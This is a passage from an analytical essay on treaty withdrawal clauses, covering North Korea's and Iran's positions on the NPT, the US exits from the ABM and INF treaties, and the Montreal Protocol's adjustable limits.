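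The non-nuclear states therefore lost some leverage when the treaty became permanent, because they have not had another chance like the 1995 vote to extract promises. It is less likely that repeated votes would have brought disarmament. Non-nuclear states have since looked for other ways to apply pressure. In 2017 more than 120 of them voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

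### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and accepted IAEA safeguards in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two further sites, which North Korea said were military.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the treaty, citing American–South Korean military exercises and what it considered the IAEA's bias. The withdrawal would take effect on 12 June, after the three-month notice period. During that period, the Security Council passed Resolution 825, asking North Korea to reconsider, and the United States opened direct talks.

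On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. General treaty law would have allowed North Korea to revoke its notice, but it did not say that it was doing so. The other parties were relieved to have it back and did not insist that it clarify the status of its notice. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

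The arrangement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The fuel deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already given all but one day of the required notice in 1993. It claimed to have no intention of making nuclear weapons.

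There are at least three ways to read this announcement:

| Reading | Date of exit |
|---|---|
| The suspension stopped the clock with one day left | 11 January 2003 |
| The old notice had lost its force, and the announcement served as a new one | 10 April 2003 |
| North Korea never gave a valid notice | No exit |

The first reading defeats the purpose of a notice period, because the events of 2002 differed from those of 1993 and the other parties had only a day to respond to them. If a state could suspend its notice one day before it took effect and use the remaining day later, it could leave at any time with almost no warning. The second reading avoids this problem. Supporters of the third reading argue that a state cannot use the clause to escape the consequences of its own violations, but Article X.1 does not say so.

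The parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the delegates did not have to decide whether to display it. The United Nations still counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties. After the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that it retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. North Korea has since carried out five more tests.

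The dispute over North Korea's withdrawal affects whether its nuclear tests broke the NPT, but it has little effect on what the country may lawfully do now, because the Security Council has separately ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons. That order binds North Korea whether or not it is a party to the treaty. The parties have been reluctant to settle the question, which also has a practical advantage. Recognising the withdrawal could make leaving look like an ordinary choice, and rejecting it would oblige them to treat a nuclear-armed state as a member.

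North Korea's two withdrawal announcements had different results partly because of the notice period. In 1993, the three-month period gave the United States time to negotiate, and North Korea stayed in the treaty for almost ten more years, although it was not honest about its activities. In 2003, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council within five weeks, but the Council only expressed concern. A clause requiring a suspended notice period to restart would have closed the loophole, but it would probably not have kept North Korea in the treaty, because the government had expelled the inspectors before it announced its exit.

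### Proposals to make withdrawal more costly

North Korea's case exposed a weakness in tying inspections to treaty membership. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A country can therefore build enrichment plants as a member, with access to foreign technology, then end inspections by leaving the treaty on three months' notice.

After 2003, governments and specialists looked for ways to prevent this without rewriting Article X. In 2005 the European Union proposed that a state should remain responsible for violations it committed before it left, and that it should no longer be free to use nuclear equipment and material it had obtained as a member. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, under which inspections would continue if a state that had violated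 its safeguards agreement gave notice of withdrawal.

The Security Council adopted a milder version in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and confirmed that a withdrawing state remains responsible for earlier violations. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. Exporters can include this condition in their own contracts without the agreement of every NPT party.

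Many non-aligned states object that the right to withdraw is part of the bargain they accepted, and that new penalties would amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure. They also see the proposals as another restriction on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers have not met their own obligations. The parties discussed withdrawal at the 2010 review but did not agree on new consequences.

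The proposals also depend on the countries that would have to enforce them. Any of the five nuclear powers can veto action by the Security Council, so a state with a protector among them has less to fear. A right to demand equipment back is of little use if the state built the equipment itself or bought it on the black market.

### Iran's threats to leave

Iran is still a party to the NPT, but its politicians have discussed withdrawal more openly since the attacks of June 2025. The government suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks. It later let inspectors visit undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones, and did not provide updated reports on its nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) records that the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 and voted on 9 September, by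 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action by the Council.

The report to the Council gave supporters of withdrawal a new argument. Later in September an Iranian lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, told parliament that a bill to leave the NPT was ready for an accelerated procedure and needed the speaker's approval, according to Mehr News Agency's *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*. In October another member said that ten such bills had enough signatures and were under review, the Iranian news site Tabnak reported. The chairman of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, has said that parliament would pass a law quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Kommersant, which adds that Russia does not want Iran to withdraw.

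Iran's National Security Council would decide whether to withdraw from the treaty, and the supreme leader, not parliament, would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026), a report from the Associated Press. The report covers a statement of 12 November in which the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity".

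The foreign ministry has not endorsed these calls. On 23 November its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had informed the ministry of a decision to leave and that Iran remained a party for the time being, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also found no sign of a formal notice. Without one, the three-month notice period has not begun. If Iran gave notice on 1 December 2026, for example, it would remain bound until 1 March 2027.

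Baghaei also claims that Iran is fulfilling its obligations, but the IAEA disputes this. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in late October that the agency could not verify Iran's nuclear material. Iran argues that it cannot provide normal access to sites that its enemies may bomb again. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The threat to leave may therefore be meant as leverage in negotiations, as North Korea's notice was in 1993.

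Iran could easily meet the formal requirements of Article X.1. It could cite the attacks on its facilities as extraordinary events, and they clearly relate to the treaty's subject. The greater obstacle is the risk of attack during the notice period. In a *Middle East Policy* article summarised by Tabnak, the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian argues that leaving the treaty to build a bomb would make Iran more vulnerable to attack before it had a working deterrent. He wants Iran to stay, although he considers the treaty's double standards serious and long-standing.

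Ahmad Bakhshayesh, a member of the parliamentary security committee, draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argues that if Iran decides to change its nuclear policy, it should build a bomb first and withdraw afterwards, according to Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*. Iran would then be violating the treaty while using its membership as cover. A longer notice period would give other countries more time to respond to a state that announced its plans, but would also give a state that feared attack more reason to hide them.

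## The American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in June 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. It had signed both with the Soviet Union, the ABM Treaty in 1972 and the INF Treaty in 1987, and neither had an end date. Their exit clauses, which are almost identically worded, are supreme-interests clauses like the NPT's, but they required six months' notice instead of three.

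The American government said it was leaving the ABM Treaty because the world had changed since it accepted the treaty, and the INF Treaty because Russia was violating it.

### What each treaty banned

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Its negotiators reasoned that if one country could shield itself from retaliation, the other would build more missiles to get through. Article I barred both countries from defending their whole territory. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut its site there in 1976.

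Article V went further, barring the parties from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

The INF Treaty (text in Reagan Library 1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years, and never to make or flight-test them again. The ban covered missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

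| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | October 1972 | June 1988 |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Exit | Six months' notice, with reasons | Six months' notice, with reasons |
| Scheduled review | Every five years | None |
| Standing body | Standing Consultative Commission | Special Verification Commission |
| On-site inspections | None | For 13 years |
| US notice | 13 December 2001 | 2 February 2019 |
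| US exit | 13 June 2002 | 2 August 2019 |

### The two commissions

American and Soviet delegations discussed compliance with the ABM Treaty in the Standing Consultative Commission. Article XIII also required them to consider "possible changes in the strategic situation" that affected the treaty, and proposals to amend it. The parties had to review the treaty as a whole every five years. Under the 1974 protocol, a party could move its defences from one permitted area to the other only once, and could give notice of the move only in a review year.

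The commission worked fairly well at first. According to an American account at the Federation of American Scientists, whenever the United States raised a concern in the early years, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or explained it satisfactorily. But the commission could only help the parties agree. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it could not impose sanctions. It also had no judge or deciding vote.

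The Special Verification Commission had a narrower job under the INF Treaty. It met at either party's request to resolve questions about compliance and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. The treaty had no periodic review. Each party could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for another five. Inspectors also continuously monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. All these inspection rights ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force, although the treaty's ban was permanent.

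### Lasers and a Siberian radar

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences that included weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty seemed to forbid testing such weapons, but in October 1985 his administration adopted a broader interpretation, under which the ban did not apply to lasers and other technologies that had not existed in 1972.

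The argument was over Article II of the ABM Treaty, which defines an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, thought this restricted the treaty's bans to those components. A statement agreed in 1972 required the parties to discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if such systems were created, and Sofaer concluded that the parties could develop and test them in the meantime. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, and Senator Sam Nunn disagreed. They thought the word "currently" showed that the list only described 1972 technology, so the ban on space-based testing also covered later technology.

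Most of this dispute was among Americans. The Reagan administration said it would respect the narrow interpretation in practice, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. In 1988, the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

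The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was violating the ABM Treaty more plainly by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking satellites. The United States complained for years in the Standing Consultative Commission without result, and at the treaty's third review, in 1988, it threatened to declare a material breach. The following year the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar.

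American pressure and Mikhail Gorbachev's interest in better relations probably achieved more than the commission did. The case also shows that a party can respond to a serious breach without leaving the treaty. The violation was hard to deny because the radar was a large, fixed building that satellites could photograph, which also made it easy to confirm that the radar had been removed.

### The demarcation agreements

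After the Cold War, the United States wanted better protection for its troops against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in 1991. The ABM Treaty did not limit such defences, but Article VI banned giving them the ability to stop long-range missiles. The article did not define that ability, so the parties needed to agree on a dividing line, which they called *demarcation*.

The Standing Consultative Commission negotiated the details, and ministers signed the results in New York in September 1997. A missile defence whose interceptors flew at no more than 3 kilometres a second would be legal if its owner never tested it against targets with speeds above 5 kilometres a second or ranges over 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, the parties agreed to the same limits on test targets but did not settle whether the systems were legal. A separate memorandum recognised Russia, Belarus,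 Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty.

None of these agreements took effect. Russia ratified them in 2000, but Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, where the Republican majority disliked the ABM Treaty and would probably have rejected them. His government also tried to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited national missile defence with a site in Alaska, but Russia refused. The treaty had a procedure for adapting to new technology, but it failed because each change needed the consent of both governments and, in the United States, of two-thirds of the Senate.

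### The notice of December 2001

President George W. Bush came to office in 2001 wanting to end the ABM Treaty. His government first suggested that the United States and Russia set it aside together, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia refused, and on 13 December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* contains the text of the withdrawal notice. The American government cited as extraordinary events the efforts of states and other groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction, the willingness of some of them to use these weapons against the United States, and the spread of long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy defences for its own territory, its forces abroad and its allies. It sent the notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, though the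 memorandum recognising them as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty had never entered into force.

Missile programmes in other countries clearly related to the treaty's subject. Terrorism was less relevant, because the attackers of 11 September had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. On the day the United States gave notice of withdrawal, Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, presented the attacks as proof that the main threat no longer came from other great powers, and argued that the old hostility between the United States and Russia had ended.

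A plea of changed circumstances under general treaty law would have been much harder to defend. The parties had told their commission in 1972 to consider changes in the strategic situation, so they could hardly say they had not foreseen any.

President Putin did not dispute the right to leave. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations circulated Putin's statement as an attachment to *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001). Putin called the decision mistaken but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had an effective means of overcoming missile defences. He asked for a legally binding agreement on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament was harsher. In January 2002 it voted by 326 to 3 for a resolution warning that the American decision prepared the ground for a new arms race, according to the Acronym Institute.

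Russia gained a new arms treaty during the six months' notice, though the ABM Treaty still ended. Bush had planned to reduce American warheads without a treaty, but in May 2002 he and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty. It required each country to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, the day it was due to expire.

The United States was ready to build missile defences as soon as the notice period ended. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Deputy Defence Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote that work on interceptor silos in Alaska would begin the next day. His article, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), also described a sea-based test that week and plans for an airborne laser. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have forbidden both.

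### Russia's reply on START II

On 14 June Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty signed in 1993 that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The treaty had never entered into force, so its signatories had only a preliminary duty not to defeat its purpose while they waited for ratification. The Russian foreign ministry ended that duty, citing the American exit from the ABM Treaty and the failure to ratify the 1997 agreements.

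Russia had prepared this response two years earlier. Its ratification law of 2000, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Russia's parliament thus decided in advance what would count as an extraordinary event, which supreme-interests clauses usually leave open.

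The threat did not deter the United States, and carrying it out had little immediate effect. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called Russia's announcement more symbolic than substantive, since START II was unlikely to take effect anyway and the Moscow Treaty had largely replaced it. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, denied that his country was retaliating. According to Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, he said that the American defence system existed only "in virtual space". But the announcement left Russia free to keep its large land-based missiles with many warheads.

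### Did the exit drive Russia's later weapons?

In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and, according to TASS, described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and Avangard, a high-speed glider that is launched on a missile and manoeuvres through the atmosphere towards its target. All three are suited to avoiding defences that intercept warheads in space.

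Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, accepts Putin's explanation, noting that Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the exit. He also thinks fear of American defences helps explain why China decided to put several warheads on some of its missiles and why, in 2021, it twice tested an orbital weapon that could carry a glider. Both countries worry more about what the American system might become than about the present one.

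The glider's history fits this account less well. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) traces Soviet work on such weapons to the late 1970s or early 1980s and says that SDI gave it a strong push after 1983. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, dates the project's origins to the mid-1980s and reports that a Russian manufacturer revived it in the mid-1990s. The ABM Treaty was in force in all those years. A test in 2004 also suggests that the engineers already had earlier work to build on in 2002.

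Russia may have taken several years after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to put money and political support behind its Avangard glider. The Jamestown Foundation's *Complexities and Challenges of Russia’s Avangard Hypersonic Glide Reentry Vehicle* reports that Putin called for a glider in 2002, but that the project was first explicitly mentioned in 2007 and apparently gained momentum only after a presidential visit to the manufacturer in 2009.

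The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favours missile defence, rejects the idea that American defences start arms races and argues that American restraint did not stop others from building up their forces. Soviet warheads multiplied during the ABM Treaty's first fifteen years, even though both sides had almost no defences to overcome. American and Russian deployed arsenals then shrank after 2002, under the Moscow Treaty and New START, whereas a simple arms race would have made them grow.

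This evidence counts against an arms race in numbers, but not in types of weapon. Russia had little reason to develop expensive ways around missile defences unless it expected those defences to improve. Soviet engineers worked on the problem when Reagan announced SDI, while the ABM Treaty was in force, and Russian engineers returned to it in the 1990s, when Congress was pressing for a national missile defence. Russia therefore seems to have reacted more to American plans for missile defence than to the treaty's end in June 2002. The American withdrawal probably made the work more urgent because it removed the limits on those plans. It also gave Putin a convenient justification in a speech less than three weeks before an election.

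Acton also argues that the United States gained little by leaving the ABM Treaty. The treaty would have allowed it 100 interceptors in North Dakota, but it had only 44 when he wrote, all in Alaska and California. Those interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. His argument is persuasive for this system, but the withdrawal notice also mentioned defences at sea and on allies' territory, which the treaty would still have banned.

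### The missile dispute under the INF Treaty

In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range prohibited by the INF Treaty. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but maintained that its maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit.

Such a disagreement could arise partly because Article VII of the treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to an account American intelligence published in 2018, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to under 500 kilometres. Each kind of test looked lawful by itself. But if both used the same missile, Russia had a ground-launched weapon of forbidden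 range, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before its fuel ran out.

American officials dated the missile's first tests to the late 2000s, after the inspections had ended. Inspectors would not necessarily have found the missile, since they could inspect only bases and facilities connected with the older missiles, but inspections might have made it riskier to deploy.

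Russia made accusations of its own, the most important about an American missile-defence base in Romania. The base's launchers were similar to those that fire cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land version could not fire them.

*The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (Arms Control Law, October 2016) reported that the United States had asked for a meeting of the Special Verification Commission. The commission met that November, for the first time since 2003, and again in December 2017, but neither government changed its position. The commission had no investigators and could not order an inspection, so it depended on evidence that Russia was unwilling to provide and that the United States did not want to reveal in full.

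Both governments also disliked the treaty for reasons unrelated to cheating. Putin had complained in 2007 that it bound Russia while other countries, including some near its borders, were acquiring the missiles it banned. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he mentioned Russia and also China, which was not a party and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States officially justified its exit by Russian cheating, but changed circumstances made leaving more attractive.

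### Breach and withdrawal together

On 4 December 2018 Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In January Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and launcher, but the United States considered this inadequate because a static display does not show a missile's range. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and, as Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records, gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

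These two steps had different legal bases:

| | Suspension | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | General law on material breach | The treaty's exit clause |
| Condition | Russia had in fact committed a serious breach | The United States decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy |
| Effect | Immediate | After six months |

Suspending the INF Treaty freed the United States from it immediately, but the suspension was lawful only if Russia had breached the treaty, which Russia denied. Withdrawal took longer but did not require proof of a breach. If the accusation had been false, the suspension would have been unlawful between February and August 2019, but the withdrawal in August would still have been valid as long as the United States had followed the withdrawal clause.

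The United States suspended the INF Treaty when it gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia then suspended it too. Neither side was observing the treaty during the six-month notice period, which removed most of the protection that such a period normally gives. In March the Pentagon said that it had begun making parts for ground-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty had prohibited before the suspension. On 18 August, sixteen days after the withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher was from the same family as those in Romania, and Russia took this as confirmation of its complaint that the Romanian launchers could fire such missiles.

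The United States had offered to stop the withdrawal if Russia destroyed all its 9M729 missiles and their launchers, so the six-month notice period extended the ultimatum. Russia had little reason to accept, since it denied the violation and destroying the missiles would have meant admitting it. Van Loon's *The Case For Keeping The INF Treaty*, written during the notice period, describes reactions ranging from praise for standing up to Russia to warnings of a new arms race.

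### The end of Russia's moratorium

After the treaty ended, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments dismissed this moratorium because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin offered to keep that missile out of European Russia and to allow mutual inspections, but the two sides reached no agreement.

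The moratorium gradually lost its meaning. In April 2024 the United States took a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for exercises. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. Russia did not have to give notice because the moratorium was only a political promise.

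The war in Ukraine produced new evidence about the original accusation. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is a party to the war, and a missile fired in 2025 may differ from one tested ten years earlier. Still, if the report is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that the missile's range was 480 kilometres.

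### Who may withdraw the United States

The American constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not mention leaving one. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. Bush and Trump ended them without asking Congress.

The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had given notice to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, as its terms allowed, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. The court ordered the case dismissed, but the majority did not agree on why. Four justices considered the dispute a political question, which the president and Congress had to resolve themselves. Justice Lewis Powell thought that courts could decide such a case, but only after Congress as a body had confronted the president. Only Justice William Brennan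 would have ruled for Carter on the merits, on the narrow ground that the president's power to recognise the government in Beijing included the power to end the treaty with Taiwan.

Two days before the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in 2002, Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House of Representatives sued to stop it. A federal district court dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, that December. It ruled that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, particularly when Congress had not authorised them to, and that the issue was also a political question.

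Neither court ruled that a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty. The argument for this power rests mainly on practice. Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, writes that governments of both parties have acted on this view, and that two editions of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, accept it as long as the withdrawal complies with international law. She adds that the president already decides alone whether to ratify a treaty after the Senate approves it. Under this reasoning, Senate approval allows the country to join a treaty without requiring it to stay.

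Opponents answer that the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and that a president cannot repeal other laws alone. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser at the State Department, has argued that leaving an agreement should require about as much participation from Congress as joining it did. Galbraith thinks this argument would be hard to win given past practice, though she notes that Congress could pass a law to block an exit.

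Congress has tried to limit presidential power to withdraw from treaties. In 2019 it required the president to inform lawmakers at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law, which no court has tested, forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

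A treaty partner therefore has to consider what future American presidents might do as well as what the treaty says. Galbraith argues that a later president could rejoin a treaty under the Senate's original approval, which would make withdrawal less final. She acknowledges that this works much better for multilateral treaties. Reviving the ABM or INF Treaty would have required Russia's agreement, and by the time a president might have wanted to do so, Russia had new weapons of its own to protect.

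### What a different clause would have changed

A fixed term could have helped or harmed the ABM Treaty, depending on when it ended. A 15-year term would have ended in October 1987, during Reagan's campaign for SDI. A 25-year term like the NPT's would have ended in October 1997, a week after the New York agreements. Clinton would have wanted to renew the treaty, but he might well have failed if renewal had required the Senate's consent. A 30-year term would have ended in October 2002, less than four months after the actual US withdrawal, and Bush could then have let the treaty lapse without naming any extraordinary event.

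A fixed term might have changed more for the INF Treaty. If it had run for 25 years, the parties would have had to decide on renewal in 2013, shortly before the public accusation. The United States could have made renewal conditional on an explanation of the missile tests or on new inspections. Russia could have let the treaty lapse instead of cheating, without being blamed in Europe for giving notice. A deadline would therefore have brought the dispute into the open earlier, but perhaps the only result would have been that the treaty ended six years sooner.

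Longer notice would have made a difference only if it had outlasted the government that wanted to leave. Bush was president until January 2009, so notice given in December 2001 would have had to run for more than seven years to reach his successor. But two years' notice of the INF withdrawal would have expired on 2 February 2021, thirteen days after Joe Biden took office. Biden used those two weeks to extend New START. He might have revoked the INF notice too, but he had been vice-president in Obama's government, which first accused Russia of violating the treaty. Both countries could also still have suspended the treaty during the notice period.

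The negotiators could have required a withdrawing state to prove extraordinary events to a neutral body, but neither government was likely to accept this. At the ABM negotiations in May 1972, Smith declared that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise America's supreme interests and justify withdrawal. Five years passed without such an agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty. Its government had wanted a broad right to leave even while it valued the treaty.

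Better inspection terms would probably have done more for the INF Treaty than a stricter exit clause. If inspections had continued after 2001 and covered new types of missile, the United States might have been able to examine a 9M729 at its base, and Russia could have proved its innocence if it was telling the truth. The ABM Treaty lacked an agreement on how much defence each side could have once other countries had long-range missiles. The parties had a commission, scheduled reviews and an amendment procedure for working that out, but by 2001 the American government no longer wanted any limit.

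## The Montreal Protocol: a permanent treaty with adjustable limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Like the ABM Treaty, it has no end date and provides for regular reviews. Both governments had to agree to and ratify any change to the ABM Treaty's limits, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a vote that binds all of them without ratification. They have done so repeatedly, and the Protocol still has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

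### A framework first, then limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone. Ten years later governments still disagreed about the remedy. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would not have required its factories to cut their output.

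In March 1985 governments signed what they could agree on, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which is unrelated to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985), the parties promise to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but they accept no limit on any chemical. The convention also created a regular conference that could adopt *protocols*, separate treaties with more specific obligations. Lawyers call a treaty like the Vienna Convention a *framework convention* because it sets out aims and procedures and leaves the limits for later.

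Two months after the convention was signed, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Protocol in September 1987, two and a half years after the convention. The convention's own institutions contributed little to this speed, since the convention did not enter into force until September 1988. But the governments had also adopted a resolution in 1985 asking the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to continue the talks on CFCs, which could proceed without waiting for ratification.

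### How the parties change the limits

The Protocol uses a common measure for each group of chemicals. A country multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's *ozone-depleting potential*, which is the damage it does to ozone relative to CFC-11, and adds up the results. If a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8), its production is 180. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so if it imports 40 and exports 60 on the same scale, it consumes 160. The CFC limits are percentages of each country's 1986 level, and the parties can tighten them by changing a percentage or a date.

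Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1987) requires the parties to assess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must appoint panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs.

After an assessment, the parties can adopt an adjustment under Article 2.9. The secretariat must circulate the proposal six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment then binds every party, normally six months after the depositary notifies them.

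Developing countries and the other parties cannot impose adjustments on each other. Suppose that 70 developing countries and 50 others vote, so that two-thirds of the votes is 80. A proposal supported by all 70 developing countries and 24 of the others has 94 votes but fails, because 24 is less than half of 50. A proposal supported by all 50 of the others and 34 developing countries has 84 votes and also fails, because 34 is less than half of 70.

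The original 1987 text, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required the two-thirds majority for an adjustment to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. A few large users could therefore block an adjustment, while developing countries, which used much less, had little influence. The parties replaced this rule when they needed countries such as China and India to join.

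By most accounts, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the evidence that the voting rule matters is indirect. The rule probably makes consensus easier to reach, because a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. At the NPT's review conferences, which in practice don't vote on the final document, one objector can block it.

The parties can adjust limits only on chemicals that the Protocol already covers. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the Protocol and ratify the amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it. By default, two-thirds of the parties must ratify an amendment, but they have usually set the threshold at twenty countries.

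### The limits on CFCs

The original Protocol froze consumption of the five main CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. It then required cuts to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The second cut was automatic unless a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of consumption voted to stop it, much like the "red light" option for extending the NPT.

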